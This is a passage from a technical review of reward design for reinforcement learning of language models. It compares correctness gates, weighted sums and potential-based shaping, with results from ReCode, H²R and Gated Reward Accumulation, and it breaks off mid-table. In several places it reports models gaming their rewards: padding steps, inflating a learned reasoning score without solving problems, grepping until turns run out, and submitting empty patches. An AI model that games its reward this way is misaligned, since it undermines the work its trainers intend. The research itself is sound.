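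All these guarantees depend on the verifier. If it accepts a wrong answer, the gate opens and the attempt receives its process reward as well. This is a practical concern in H²R, where a language-model judge also checks whether the proofs are correct, although it can compare them with a human-written reference solution.

### Why a gate can still cost accuracy

A gate guarantees the order of individual attempts. It does not guarantee that the model with the highest average reward is the one that is right most often. Under $c(0.6 + 0.4p)$, compare two models:

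- One is right 50% of the time and always has $p = 1$. Its average reward is $0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.50$.
- The other is right 80% of the time and always has $p = 0$. Its average reward is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$.

The less accurate model earns more, even though no wrong attempt ever outscored a right one.

How much accuracy can be lost this way follows from the formula. The bound below is plain arithmetic, not a published theorem or an experimental result. Suppose wrong attempts earn 0 and correct ones earn between $L$ and $H$. A model with accuracy $a$ then has an average reward between $aL$ and $aH$. A less accurate model, with accuracy $a'$, can overtake it only if $a'H > aL$, which means

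$$\frac{a'}{a} > \frac{L}{H}$$

For the gate with a floor of 0.6, the ratio $L/H$ is 0.6. In the example $a'/a$ is 0.625, just enough for a reversal. The table applies the bound to a model that is right 80% of the time, using gates whose highest reward is 1:

| Floor | Accuracy a rival needs to draw level, at best |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure product) | just above 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 72% |

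Leaving out its formatting bonus, StructReward gives correct answers a reward between 0.25 and about 1.11, depending on how well the steps match the reference and whether the last step agrees with the stated answer. The lowest reward is 0.22 times the highest, so in the worst case a model with 18% accuracy could receive the same average reward as one with 80%.

A sum gives even less protection. With the same two weights, $0.6c + 0.4p$ also ranks every correct attempt above every wrong one. But a model with perfect process scores now receives 0.4 even for wrong answers, so it matches the model with 80% accuracy and $p = 0$ at only 13% accuracy, compared with 48% under the gate.

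These extreme cases compare perfect working with worthless working. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used a pure product, which gives no protection according to the bound. It trained models to fix bugs and multiplied the test result by a second model's estimate of the probability that a human had written the fix. On average, this reward equals the share of fixes that pass times the average score of the passing fixes. Accuracy still rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the test result alone, while the edits stayed as small as human ones. A small edit can correct most of these programs, so the model rarely had to choose between keeping the edit small and making it correct.

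The conflict is more likely on hard problems. Suppose a tidy method solves a problem 50% of the time, while trial and error solves it 80% of the time but leaves abandoned steps that the scorer marks as wrong. A low floor then favours the tidy method.

Damani and colleagues cite the lack of a weighting coefficient as an advantage of multiplying. But the product still fixes the tradeoff between quality and correctness, because doubling the average quality raises the reward exactly as much as doubling the pass rate. They also note that the quality factor must never be negative. If it were, a model could raise its reward by being right less often.

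A designer who wants to put average accuracy first needs a different kind of rule. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines one that first keeps only the policies (ways for the model to behave) whose average on the most important objective is within a chosen tolerance of the best, then selects among those by the next objective. With a small tolerance, it would pick the 80% model in the example. The rule compares averages over many attempts, so changing the formula that scores each attempt is not enough to implement it.

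With an ordinary gate, the simplest precaution is to raise the floor, but this also shrinks the difference in reward between good and poor working. With a floor of 0.9, A would earn 0.99 and B 0.94. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) gives some evidence that a small difference can be enough. It varied the process weight in a gated reward from 0 to 1 on logic tasks, setting the floor to 1 minus that weight. With no process reward, training pushed the model's performance at abductive reasoning (inferring an explanation from observations) below its starting level. A process weight of 0.2, which gives a floor of 0.8, was enough to recover it.

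### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping, the older result that Zhang and colleagues used to justify Conditional Reward Modeling, avoids both order reversals and the accuracy trade-off. Researchers developed it in response to failures caused by simply adding extra rewards. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives the similar example of a football-playing program that earns a reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Language models fail in the same way when they write empty steps to collect step rewards.

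Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved the problem by rewarding changes in a potential. A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, for example an estimate of how promising it is. In a reasoning task, the state is the problem plus everything written so far. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns the additional reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

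where $\gamma$ is the discount, the factor by which rewards lose value with each step of delay. Going round in a circle no longer pays, because the model gives back on the way out whatever it earned on the way in.

With $\gamma = 1$, the additional rewards of an attempt that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_n$ add up to

$$\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because all the values in between cancel. The potential of every finished attempt must be zero, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. That is the same for every attempt at the problem.

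Take the pen problem, and suppose the potential is 0.4 at the start, then 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 after the first three correct steps. The values are made up:

| Attempt | Additional step rewards | Their sum | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.1, +0.2, +0.2, −0.9 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Near miss | +0.1, +0.2, +0.2, −0.9 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Lucky guess | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

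The good steps earn reward as they happen, the last step cancels it, and the gap between right and wrong answers stays exactly 1. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the total changes by a constant that does not depend on the policy, so the best policies stay the best. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for every policy, including imperfect ones, which matters for language models because they never reach the optimum. A model that is right 80% of the time stays ahead of one that is right 50% of the time, whatever potential the designer chooses.

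With shaping, the lucky guess in the table earns as much as the full solution, and A and B would get equal totals for the same reason. Shaping can help a model learn faster, but it cannot teach the model to favor well-reasoned correct answers over other correct answers. Shaping also works only if the training algorithm credits each step separately. The basic form of GRPO first adds up all the rewards of an attempt, so shaping adds the same constant to every attempt in the group, and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

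#### Why a gated bonus has no such guarantee

A gated bonus arrives when the attempt ends, so no later reward cancels it. To write the bonus $0.4cp$ as a potential, a designer would have to give finished attempts different potentials according to their quality. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) shows that a nonzero potential in a final state can change the best policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise requires the potential to be zero in every final state.

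Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any addition without the potential form may lead to a worse policy unless the designer can assume more about the task. For a gate, one such assumption would be that the model can always write a correct answer with a perfect process score. Its best behaviour under the gate would then also be the most accurate. A real model cannot write such an answer to every problem, so it may have to give up some accuracy for better-looking steps, as in the 50% and 80% example.

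Designers give up the guarantee partly on purpose. They add the bonus so that A ranks above B, which a reward that left all rankings unchanged could not achieve.

Some recent papers claim more for their bonuses than the theorem seems to allow. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) adds a score for the quality of the model's thinking and presents a proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged. In its derivation, the score is zero for the bare problem, and the total for a complete response is the score of the finished text. This total varies between responses, but the original theorem requires the potential to return to zero at the end. Adding a verifier to Conditional Reward Modeling creates the same difficulty, because the step rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, which also varies between attempts.

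*TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, tests whether the model could answer correctly before and after a tool call and rewards the difference, which has the form of a change in potential. But the training algorithm normalises rewards across a group instead of applying them step by step, so the paper calls the theorem a soundness argument and does not claim that the guarantee carries over to the whole method. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) adds the practical condition that the discount in the shaping term must match the one used for the reward itself.

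*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempts score highest, even if it is given only once. Bonuses given at every step are worse because they can favour longer attempts.

### The case for adding

A sum is useful because it still provides a training signal when the answer is wrong. The equal sum gives C 0.45 and D 0.10, so training can move the model towards C's nearly correct working, whereas every gate in the first table gives both attempts 0. If a model fails on every attempt at a problem, a sum still distinguishes better failures from worse ones, while a hard gate leaves the model nothing to learn from. A sum is also simple to build and adjust, since each term has its own weight and the process score can be computed without waiting for the verifier.

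The drawback of adding is that the process score alone determines what the model learns from its failures. Adding is therefore safest when a program, or something equally hard to fool, computes that score.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tested this case on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters and defined the process reward as the share of its steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for overlong attempts. The reward was $\lambda p + (1 - \lambda)c$, and the results were:

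| Process weight $\lambda$ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (process only) | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 49.30% |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75% |

The best mixture, $\lambda = 0.9$, most clearly violates the weight condition. It gives 0.675 to a wrong answer with three of four steps correct, but only 0.10 to a right answer with no matching steps. Ranking a wrong answer above a right one is evidently not always harmful. One likely explanation is that the reference calculations normally end with the answer itself, so this process score already includes much of the outcome, and a model could not keep scoring highly by writing fluent nonsense.

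A process weight of 0.1 did 4.45 points worse than no process reward at all, and the reason is unclear. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted. But they ran each condition only once and describe the differences as indicative, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to chance.

Accuracy was also a misleading measure of reasoning quality. On 45 test questions, only 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome only and 60% for the 0.9 mixture. The process-only model's solutions also tended to be verbose, and their length differed most from the reference. Giving the final answer a small weight seems to have kept solutions better formed and closer to the reference length, but it lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and 45 questions are too few to be sure of the benefit.

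Two studies of logical reasoning, both with a 3-billion-parameter model, used a program called Z3 to check whether each step follows. *Rubric as Reward* splits the reward into five separately weighted criteria. A program can check the answer, the validity of the steps and the format, but it takes judgement to tell whether the model uses the premises and whether its reasoning is complete. Of five reward designs, the one built from the checkable criteria produced the most accurate model, which scored 51.8% on 166 hard problems, 6.6 percentage points (about 11 problems) above the baseline.

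Listing the criteria separately also worked better than merging the same checks into one score. But training improved the checkable criteria while making the others worse, which the paper calls an "optimization tax". Designs with almost the same accuracy could differ considerably in reasoning quality. A weighted sum improves what it measures, and a designer who cares about completeness can't assume that valid steps will ensure it.

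*Logic-Verified GRPO* compared proportional credit for valid steps with an outcome reward. Both raised overall accuracy by 8 to 10 points, but they differed on problems where the right answer is "Unknown" because the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. Step credit raised accuracy on these from 41.7% to 55.6%, while the outcome reward lowered it to 38.9%. An outcome reward does not directly train a model to distinguish between failing to find a proof and there being none. The percentages are consistent with 15, 20 and 14 correct answers out of 36, so the difference may come from very few problems.

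When the process score comes from a language-model judge, a small weight is the more cautious choice. Jamwal and Bhat tested weights of 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35, all below their limit of 0.4, on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model wrote its reasoning as pairs of questions and answers, and the judge scored each pair for relevance and quality. The table shows how often a single attempt was correct on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target:

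| Judge weight | GSM8K | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.50% | 59.90% |
| 0.1 | 40.81% | 61.80% |
| 0.25 | 42.11% | 60.10% |
| 0.35 | 42.57% | 62.30% |

No reward hacking or collapse appeared at any of these weights. The judge helped only slightly, adding at most 1.1 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on Countdown, where the test had only 50 problems. Each setting was run once, and one of the three positive weights did worse than no judge on GSM8K. The question-and-answer format mattered far more, raising accuracy on Countdown from 48.63% to 59.90% without any contribution from the judge.

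In an earlier version with a heavier judge weight, the model began to write wordy pairs with little content. Jamwal and Bhat stopped this by limiting the weight and adding penalties for length and poor structure at the same time, so their experiments don't show whether the limit alone would have been enough.

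## Paying for good reasoning only when the answer is right

A small weight can limit the damage a fallible judge does, but a gate is the more common safeguard. Three systems use one, for code, mathematics and problems with images. The first two were also trained without the gate, which gives some direct evidence on whether it matters.

### ReCode

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs. The model writes its reasoning first and the code second, and its reward has three terms:

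$$R = R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{out}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{out}} = 1]\; R_{\text{proc}}$$

$R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the response has the required format. $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{proc}}$ scores the reasoning between 0 and 1, and the symbol in front of it is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. A correctly formatted response therefore earns 1 if its program fails and between 2 and 3 if it passes. Once all attempts in a group have the right format, the format point cancels out when they are compared. This leaves a gated reward of 0 for a failing program and between 1 and 2 for a passing one, so a passing program gets at least half the maximum whatever its reasoning score.

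The reasoning score comes from a trained model. For each coding problem, a larger language model wrote a line of reasoning, an improved version, and a version deliberately damaged with a factual error, a missing step or an irrelevant detour. The scoring model learned to give the better text in each pair the higher score, so nobody had to mark steps by hand.

ReCode's gate relies on this scorer, which picks the worse reasoning in more than a third of comparisons. Fan and colleagues tested it on 219 pairs that two of them had checked by hand. It preferred the sounder reasoning 62.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. GPT-4-Turbo, a much more expensive judge, did so 63.7% of the time.

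The table gives the share of problems solved, in percent. The last column averages nine scores from four coding benchmarks.

| Training | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench, easy | LiveCodeBench, medium | LiveCodeBench, hard | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, outcome and format | 85.9 | 58.5 | 15.1 | 9.7 | 54.9 |
| ReCode | 90.9 | 68.3 | 20.8 | 9.7 | 58.5 |

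ReCode beat outcome-only training by 3.6 points on average and did at least as well on all nine scores. The largest gap was on the easy LiveCodeBench problems, but the percentages are consistent with 28 and 24 correct programs out of 41, a difference of only four. On the hard problems, the bonus made no difference. ReCode's responses on LiveCodeBench were also 23.4% shorter, so the scorer does not seem to have rewarded padding.

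The same scorer, trained only on reasoning about code, also helped a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model averaged 51.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 48.0% with outcome-only training. Accuracy on MATH500 was 83.0% with both methods, and the lead on AIME 2024 amounts to two problems out of 30.

### Hard gate, soft gate or plain addition

ReCode's lead over outcome-only training shows that the bonus is useful, but not that it needs a gate. To test the gate itself, Fan and colleagues trained the same model with two other formulas. One simply adds the reasoning score:

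$$R = R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{out}} + R_{\text{proc}}$$

The other uses a soft gate, which scales the score by the share of tests $P$ that the program passes:

$$R = R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{out}} + P\, R_{\text{proc}}$$

Consider a program that fails one test in ten but has a perfect reasoning score, and a program that passes every test but has a reasoning score of 0:

| Formula | Fails one test, reasoning 1.0 | Passes all tests, reasoning 0 |
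|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Soft gate | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Addition | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Over the first 500 training steps, both alternatives did worse on LiveCodeBench than the hard gate, and addition did worst. Under addition, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while coding performance stalled, which suggests that the model had learned to raise its reasoning score instead of solving the problems. With the hard gate, the reasoning score rose slowly and stayed moderate, and coding performance improved steadily.

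Fan and colleagues published these results as curves for a single model, and the main training run lasted 1,600 steps. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a fully trained model.

The soft gate's poor result is more surprising, because a failing program always earns less than 2 under that formula, so every passing program still outranks every failing one in the same format. Plain addition at worst allows a tie between them. The harm probably comes from comparisons among failures. When every attempt at a problem fails some tests, the reasoning score helps determine which failure the model learns to imitate. Fan and colleagues argue that scores for the reasoning behind incorrect programs are inherently noisy and easy to exploit.

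The quality of the scorer still matters when its reward is gated. Fan and colleagues replaced their scorer with an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, kept the hard gate, and got worse results over the same 500 steps.

### The same comparison in mathematics

Tu and colleagues compared the three options using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Their hard gate is the one described earlier, with a floor of 0.6. Each problem in their dataset has three parts that build on one another, and the model has to solve the third. In this comparison, the model was given expert solutions to the first two parts as hints during training, but not in the test.

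| Gate | Accuracy | Average process score (1 to 5) | Wrong responses scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.13% | 3.21 | 34.2% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 3.45 | 18.7% |
| Hard | 45.65% | 3.89 | 0.0% |

The order is the same as in ReCode, but the evidence is weak. Of the dataset's 151 problems, 105 were used for training, which left only 46 for testing. The three accuracies correspond to 18, 19 and 21 solved problems, so the hard gate beat no gate by only three. When Tu and colleagues trained this model three times without hints, changing only the random seed, it solved 11, 15 and 16 problems.

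The paper's tuning results give another estimate of the noise. Training used groups of two attempts, so the GRPO formula gives +1 to the higher-scoring attempt and −1 to the other whenever their rewards differ, even slightly. Changing the floor of a hard gate from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.7 never changes which attempt scores higher, so all three floors should give the same training signal. But the reported accuracies were 42.75%, 45.65% and 42.03%, each averaged over three runs. If the training followed the standard formula, that 3.6-point spread is due to chance, and it is nearly as large as the 4.35-point gap between the hard and soft gates.

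The comparison also favors the hard gate because its 45.65% is the best result from nine combinations of floor and judge threshold. The other eight hard-gate combinations scored between 39.37% and 42.75%. The soft gate's result falls inside that range, and the result without a gate is just below it.

#### One judge for both signals

H²R's judge, o3-mini, gives both a correctness verdict and a process score in a single reply. If it mistakes an invalid proof for a valid one, it is therefore likely to rate the reasoning highly too.

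Tu and colleagues did check the judge's verdicts on correctness. Two other language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were slightly stricter but ranked the training conditions in the same order, and a human audit matched the judge's verdict on 23 of 25 responses. These checks support the benefit of hints, but none of them compared the gates.

The 0.0% in the table also needs care. The judge's instructions limit the process score of a wrong response to 3, so "3 or more" means exactly 3. If no wrong response had scored 3 under the hard gate, then wrong responses would average at most 2. Even with a perfect 5 for every correct response, the overall average could not exceed

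$$0.4565 \times 5 + 0.5435 \times 2 = 3.37$$

The reported average is 3.89, so the 0.0% can't describe the judge's scores for the same responses. It most likely means that no wrong response received reward for a high process score, which is true of every hard gate by definition.

The 34.2% figure without a gate suggests that the judge gave about a third of wrong responses the highest score its instructions allowed.

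Even without a gate, such scores could hardly have ranked wrong answers above right ones. If the ungated version kept the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a wrong response could earn at most 0.3, and a correct one would earn at least 0.7. With groups of two, removing the gate would then change training only when both responses were wrong. Any real harm would have come from using the judge's scores to favor one wrong response over the other, as seems to have happened with ReCode's soft gate.

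Another Stanford student project tested the gate on hard problems from MATH, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a 7-billion-parameter policy model. Accuracy was 52% with an outcome reward, 50% with a plain sum of outcome and process rewards, and 59% with the gate, which added the process reward only when the answer was correct. On GSM8K, the plain sum reached 81% and the outcome reward 74%, but the students did not test the gate. The project agrees with the other two comparisons on harder problems, but it adds little evidence because the test sets were small and the runs lasted only 100 to 200 steps.

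### What the bonus pays for

*StructReward*, which matches steps against a reference solution, needs no learned judge. Its full formula is

$$R = 0.10\,F + 0.25\,C + 0.75\,C\,P\,(1 + 0.15\,K)$$

$F$ is 1 for a valid format and $C$ is 1 for a correct answer. $P$ is the share of the model's steps whose results match the reference, in the right order and with no reference step counted twice. $K$ is 1 if the last step's result agrees with the stated answer.

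The designers' stated reason for the gate is that partial matches should not compensate for a wrong answer. Applied to the pen problem, whose reference results are 84, 69, 23 and 18, the formula gives these rewards:

| Attempt, in a valid format | Steps matched | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 4 of 4 | right | 1.21 |
| Full working, but 17 written as the answer | 4 of 4 | wrong | 0.10 |
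| Right answer with no matching step | none | right | 0.35 |
| Valid route through 84, 28, 5, 23 and 18 | 3 of 5 | right | 0.87 |
| Lucky guess, 15 + 3 = 18 | 1 of 1 | right | 1.21 |

The second row shows how strict the gate is. If the model gets every step right but copies its result wrongly into the answer field, it gets no more reward than it would for well-formatted nonsense. A correct answer with no matching steps gets more than three times as much.

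The last two rows show errors in the process score that the gate can't correct. The valid alternative loses credit because two of its intermediate results are not in the reference, a limitation *StructReward* acknowledges. The lucky guess earns the full reward because its only step ends in 18, which matches the last step of the reference, and $P$ is an average over only the steps the model wrote. Dividing by the number of steps removes the incentive to pad, but it also encourages the model to leave out any step that might not match.

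Models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters gained 3.6 to 4.4 points on average from the complete method, which also includes supervised training and exercises in finding errors. Because none of the published ablations removes the gate, the gains are only weak evidence of its effect.

In *HaPRL*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) designed a process score to expose lucky answers. They trained models to answer questions about small details in large images by zooming in on one region after another. For 1,104 training questions, they recorded how a person searched the same image with a mouse. A language-model judge receives a summary of the human search and scores the model's search on five criteria, including whether the model found enough evidence for its answer. The reward is the product $R = c\,p$. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its process score, so running the judge only on right answers saves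 computation.

Chen and colleagues compared this reward with an outcome reward on four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and six benchmarks, and it gave higher accuracy in all 24 cases. The largest improvement was on a 4-billion-parameter model, whose average accuracy rose from 33.98% to 44.26%. The accuracy bound in the previous section guarantees nothing for a pure product, but accuracy did not fall in these experiments.

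The results also show why an outcome reward may not be enough. On the hardest benchmark, outcome-only training raised accuracy by 28.6% in relative terms, while the judged search quality of the correct answers fell by 8.4%.

HaPRL's judge used human search records that the outcome reward did not have, so HaPRL's advantage does not come from the gate alone. Testing the gate's effect would require adding the same process score without the gate.

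*SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses the same kind of multiplicative reward for written reasoning. A rule-based verifier checks the answer and, if it is correct, a judge assesses whether the solution is concise, useful and free of local flaws. Giving this bonus to wrong answers would be risky, because a model could earn it by writing short or fluent text.

### Imitating only the correct attempts

A designer can gate the training method instead of the reward. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a step if the model then assigns the reference answer a higher probability than it did after any earlier step. This process reward has no correctness gate, so a wrong attempt can earn it. A separate outcome reward scores the final answer.

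The gate applies to a third part of training, in which the model imitates its own successful attempts. For $G$ attempts $y_i$ at a problem $x$, this part minimises

$$-\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} f_i\, c_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if the format is valid and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right. Attempts that fail either condition drop out of the sum. Training makes each remaining attempt more probable as a whole, as if it were a worked example. This includes lucky guesses in the right format, because this gate does not check the reasoning.

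For a 3-billion-parameter model, removing gated imitation hardly changed the average on four text benchmarks, which went from 65.1% to 64.9%. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 4 points higher without it. The average on four image benchmarks fell much more, from 59.0% to 53.0%, slightly below the 54.2% achieved with an outcome reward. These results come from single runs. They compare gated imitation with no imitation, so they don't show what would happen if the model also imitated its failures.

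### Sound reasoning spoilt by a slip

The obvious objection to a hard gate is that it rewards the near miss in the pen problem no more than nonsense. Fan and colleagues noticed the same problem in code and call it the reasoning-implementation gap. For example, a program with a good plan may fail because of a missing import, while one with a flawed plan may happen to pass.

Their appendix suggests how common such cases might be. They had a 32-billion-parameter model write 50 programs for each of a set of coding problems, and GPT-4o-mini judged the reasoning. They then set aside the programs that did not follow their own reasoning, which left 33,146:

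| Reasoning, according to the judge | Passed | Failed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3,133 | 8,376 | 27% |
| Flawed | 5,051 | 16,586 | 23% |

At face value, these figures strongly support the objection. Nearly three quarters of the attempts with flawless reasoning failed, and under ReCode's own gate, all 8,376 of those failed attempts would have received no reward for their reasoning. Of the programs that passed, 62% had flawed reasoning.

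However, the same figures are a reason to doubt the judge's accuracy. If a plan is sound and the code follows it, the program should usually pass. Missing imports are unlikely to explain more than 8,000 failures, so many of the "flawless" plans probably contained errors that the judge overlooked. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 cases and agreed with the judge on 91, but human readers can also overlook a plan's failure to handle an unusual input. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained only on outcomes wrote a program to recognise perfect squares that didn't handle negative numbers correctly. The program passed the basic tests but failed the more thorough ones.

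Fan and colleagues present the table as evidence that good reasoning is associated with correct code, and report a very small p-value. But the pass rates differ by only four percentage points, and their test treats 50 attempts at the same problem as independent. If a reward function gave an ungated bonus whenever this judge rated the reasoning flawless, 8,376 bonuses would go to failing programs and 3,133 to passing ones. Training would then depend heavily on the judge being right where the tests disagree with it.

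The designers' reply is essentially that tests are strict, a learned score is easier to exploit, and a failed test is itself a reason to distrust a high score. The gate withholds some deserved credit to avoid rewarding a larger number of doubtful cases. The loss is also smaller when other attempts at the problem succeed. A sound plan that fails in one attempt because of a missing import may work in another, which then earns both the outcome reward and the bonus.

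Tu and colleagues also recognise this drawback. They criticise outcome rewards for giving nothing to a derivation that is correct until its last step, but their own gate does the same. To address this, they supply hints during training so that more attempts reach the right answer and pass the gate. *SCOPE-RL* applies its gate only in a second stage of training, after a first stage that can reward partial progress.

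*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends a smooth gate instead of a hard one. If $f$ is a correctness score between 0 and 1, it multiplies the rewards for good behaviour by

$$f \cdot \sigma(f), \quad \text{where} \quad \sigma(f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

With the smooth gate, a completely wrong answer still earns no bonus for good behaviour, a half-correct one earns 31% of it, and a fully correct one earns 73%. The practical benefit is that partly correct answers can earn part of the bonus. GRPO never differentiates the reward, so keeping it differentiable, a stated advantage of the gate, does not matter there. With a yes-or-no verifier, $f$ is always 0 or 1, and the smooth gate is a hard gate with a smaller bonus. Where correctness comes in degrees, ReCode's result with test pass rates is a reason for caution, although its soft gate used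 a different formula.

Neither kind of gate helps when correctness is close to zero on every attempt. *What Broke & Why* warns that strict gating on very hard tasks can recreate the cold-start problem, in which a model succeeds too rarely to learn from its successes. Agrawal and colleagues point out that outcome-only GRPO has the same weakness. The objection to gating is strongest on such problems, because a sound plan has no successful attempt through which to earn credit.

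## Ordering several conditions: format, tool use, submission and success

A model can fail at many stages of a long task before it reaches the final test. An agent that repairs software, for example, has to write commands that a program can parse, call its tools with valid arguments and submit a change to the code before that change can be tested. A designer who rewards several of these stages has to decide which rewards depend on which, and how well the model must do at one stage before the reward for another counts.

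### Which condition comes first

The format condition comes before the correctness condition because a verifier cannot check an answer it cannot find in the response. Bonuses for good intermediate steps usually come last because they are worth giving only if the task succeeds.

*Guided by Trajectories* (2026), a method for models that use tools while they reason, follows this order. A response earns 1 for a valid format and −1 for an invalid one. The answer earns a reward only if the format is valid, and a trained model scores the quality of the whole attempt only if the answer reward is above zero. The answer reward is an F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer. If F1 counts shared words, as it usually does in question answering, a wrong answer that shares one word with the reference still earns a reward above zero, so the attempt is also scored for quality.

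The same reasoning applies within a single tool call. Suppose a task requires a flight search with Paris as the destination, but the model calls a weather tool for Paris instead. A reward that simply adds scores for the tool name and the arguments would still give credit for the matching argument, a fault that *MATCH* (2026) calls "credit leakage". The reward in *MATCH* counts the arguments only if the tool name is correct. It also adds a small format term that doesn't depend on this condition.

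Agents that plan several tool calls at once can also receive reward for the plan. *ParaAgent* (2026) scores a plan by whether the agent respects the dependencies among the tools it has chosen, and counts positive scores only if the outcome is good enough. A plan can respect these dependencies and still leave out a tool that the task requires. On ToolBench, one of two benchmarks, removing this gate reduced success more than removing any other reward component tested. The gate does not apply to negative scores, so a bad plan still lowers the agent's reward when the attempt fails.

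### Gated Reward Accumulation

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, worked out a general rule for ordering conditions and tested it on software repair. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate attempts by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. The model had at most 15 turns per attempt. On each turn it called one of four tools: a command line, a file editor, a web search, or Submit, which turned its changes into a patch and ended the attempt.

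Gated Reward Accumulation (G-RA) gives every reward a priority. Higher-priority rewards also have gate values, the scores they must reach before lower-priority rewards count.

| Reward | Priority | Gate value | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 3 (highest) | 0 | −2 for never submitting, −1 for an empty patch, 0 for a patch that fails the tests, 10 for one that passes |
| Format, each turn | 2 | 0 | 0.1 if valid, otherwise 0 |
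| Tool call runs without error, each turn | 1 | none | 0.1 if it does, otherwise 0 |
| Choice of tool, each turn | 1 | none | 0.2 for the command line, editor or Submit, 0.1 for web search |

A single turn can earn 0.4, so 15 turns can earn 6.0. The next table compares four attempts, assuming that every turn earns the full 0.4 and that a failing patch is enough to open the gate:

| Attempt | Outcome | Step rewards | Plain sum | G-RA |
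|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches files for 15 turns, never submits | −2 | 6.0 | 4.0 | −2 |
| Submits an empty patch on turn 5 | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1 |
| Submits a failing patch on turn 5 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fixes the bug on turn 10 | 10 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

With a plain sum, searching until time runs out earns twice as much reward as submitting a failing patch on turn 5. Fixing the bug earns far more, but this model fixed only about one bug in 500, so the 10 points for success add just 0.02 to its average reward.

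As expected from these numbers, when the model was trained with the plain sum, the total reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The model repeatedly called `grep`, a command that searches files for text, until it ran out of turns. In one published attempt, it spent its turns looking for a file whose location the bug report had already given.

The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, as percentages averaged over three random seeds. "Completed" is the share of attempts in which the model called Submit, and "changed" is the share in which it had also modified the code.

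| Training steps | Plain sum: completed | Plain sum: changed | G-RA: completed | G-RA: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6 | 19.6 | 47.6 | 19.6 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 6.6 | 67.0 | 23.8 |
| 50 | 12.4 | 4.6 | 79.0 | 22.2 |
| 75 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 93.8 | 22.4 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 80.6 | 17.2 |

G-RA prevented the collapse, but it did not make the model better at fixing bugs. The model resolved 0.2% of issues, or one in 500, both before training and at every G-RA checkpoint.

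Empty patches account for most of the rise in completion, 43.4 of the 46.2 percentage points. At step 75, 93.8% of attempts ended in a submission but only 22.4% had changed any code, so 71.4% submitted an empty patch, up from 28.0% before training. The outcome reward encourages this because an empty patch scores −1 and a missing one −2. DeepSeek-R1 submitted in only 18.8% of its attempts in the same environment but still resolved 5.4% of the issues.

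On a second benchmark of 50 Linux kernel crashes, more of the gain came from real changes. By step 75, completion had risen from 22% to 86%, and the share of attempts with changed code had risen from 12% to 42%. The model resolved none of the crashes before or after training.

### Where to set the gate

Sun and colleagues also varied the gate value of the outcome reward. The third column below, taken from the completion figures, shows how often the model met each condition before training.

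| Gate value | Step rewards count if the model | Met at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
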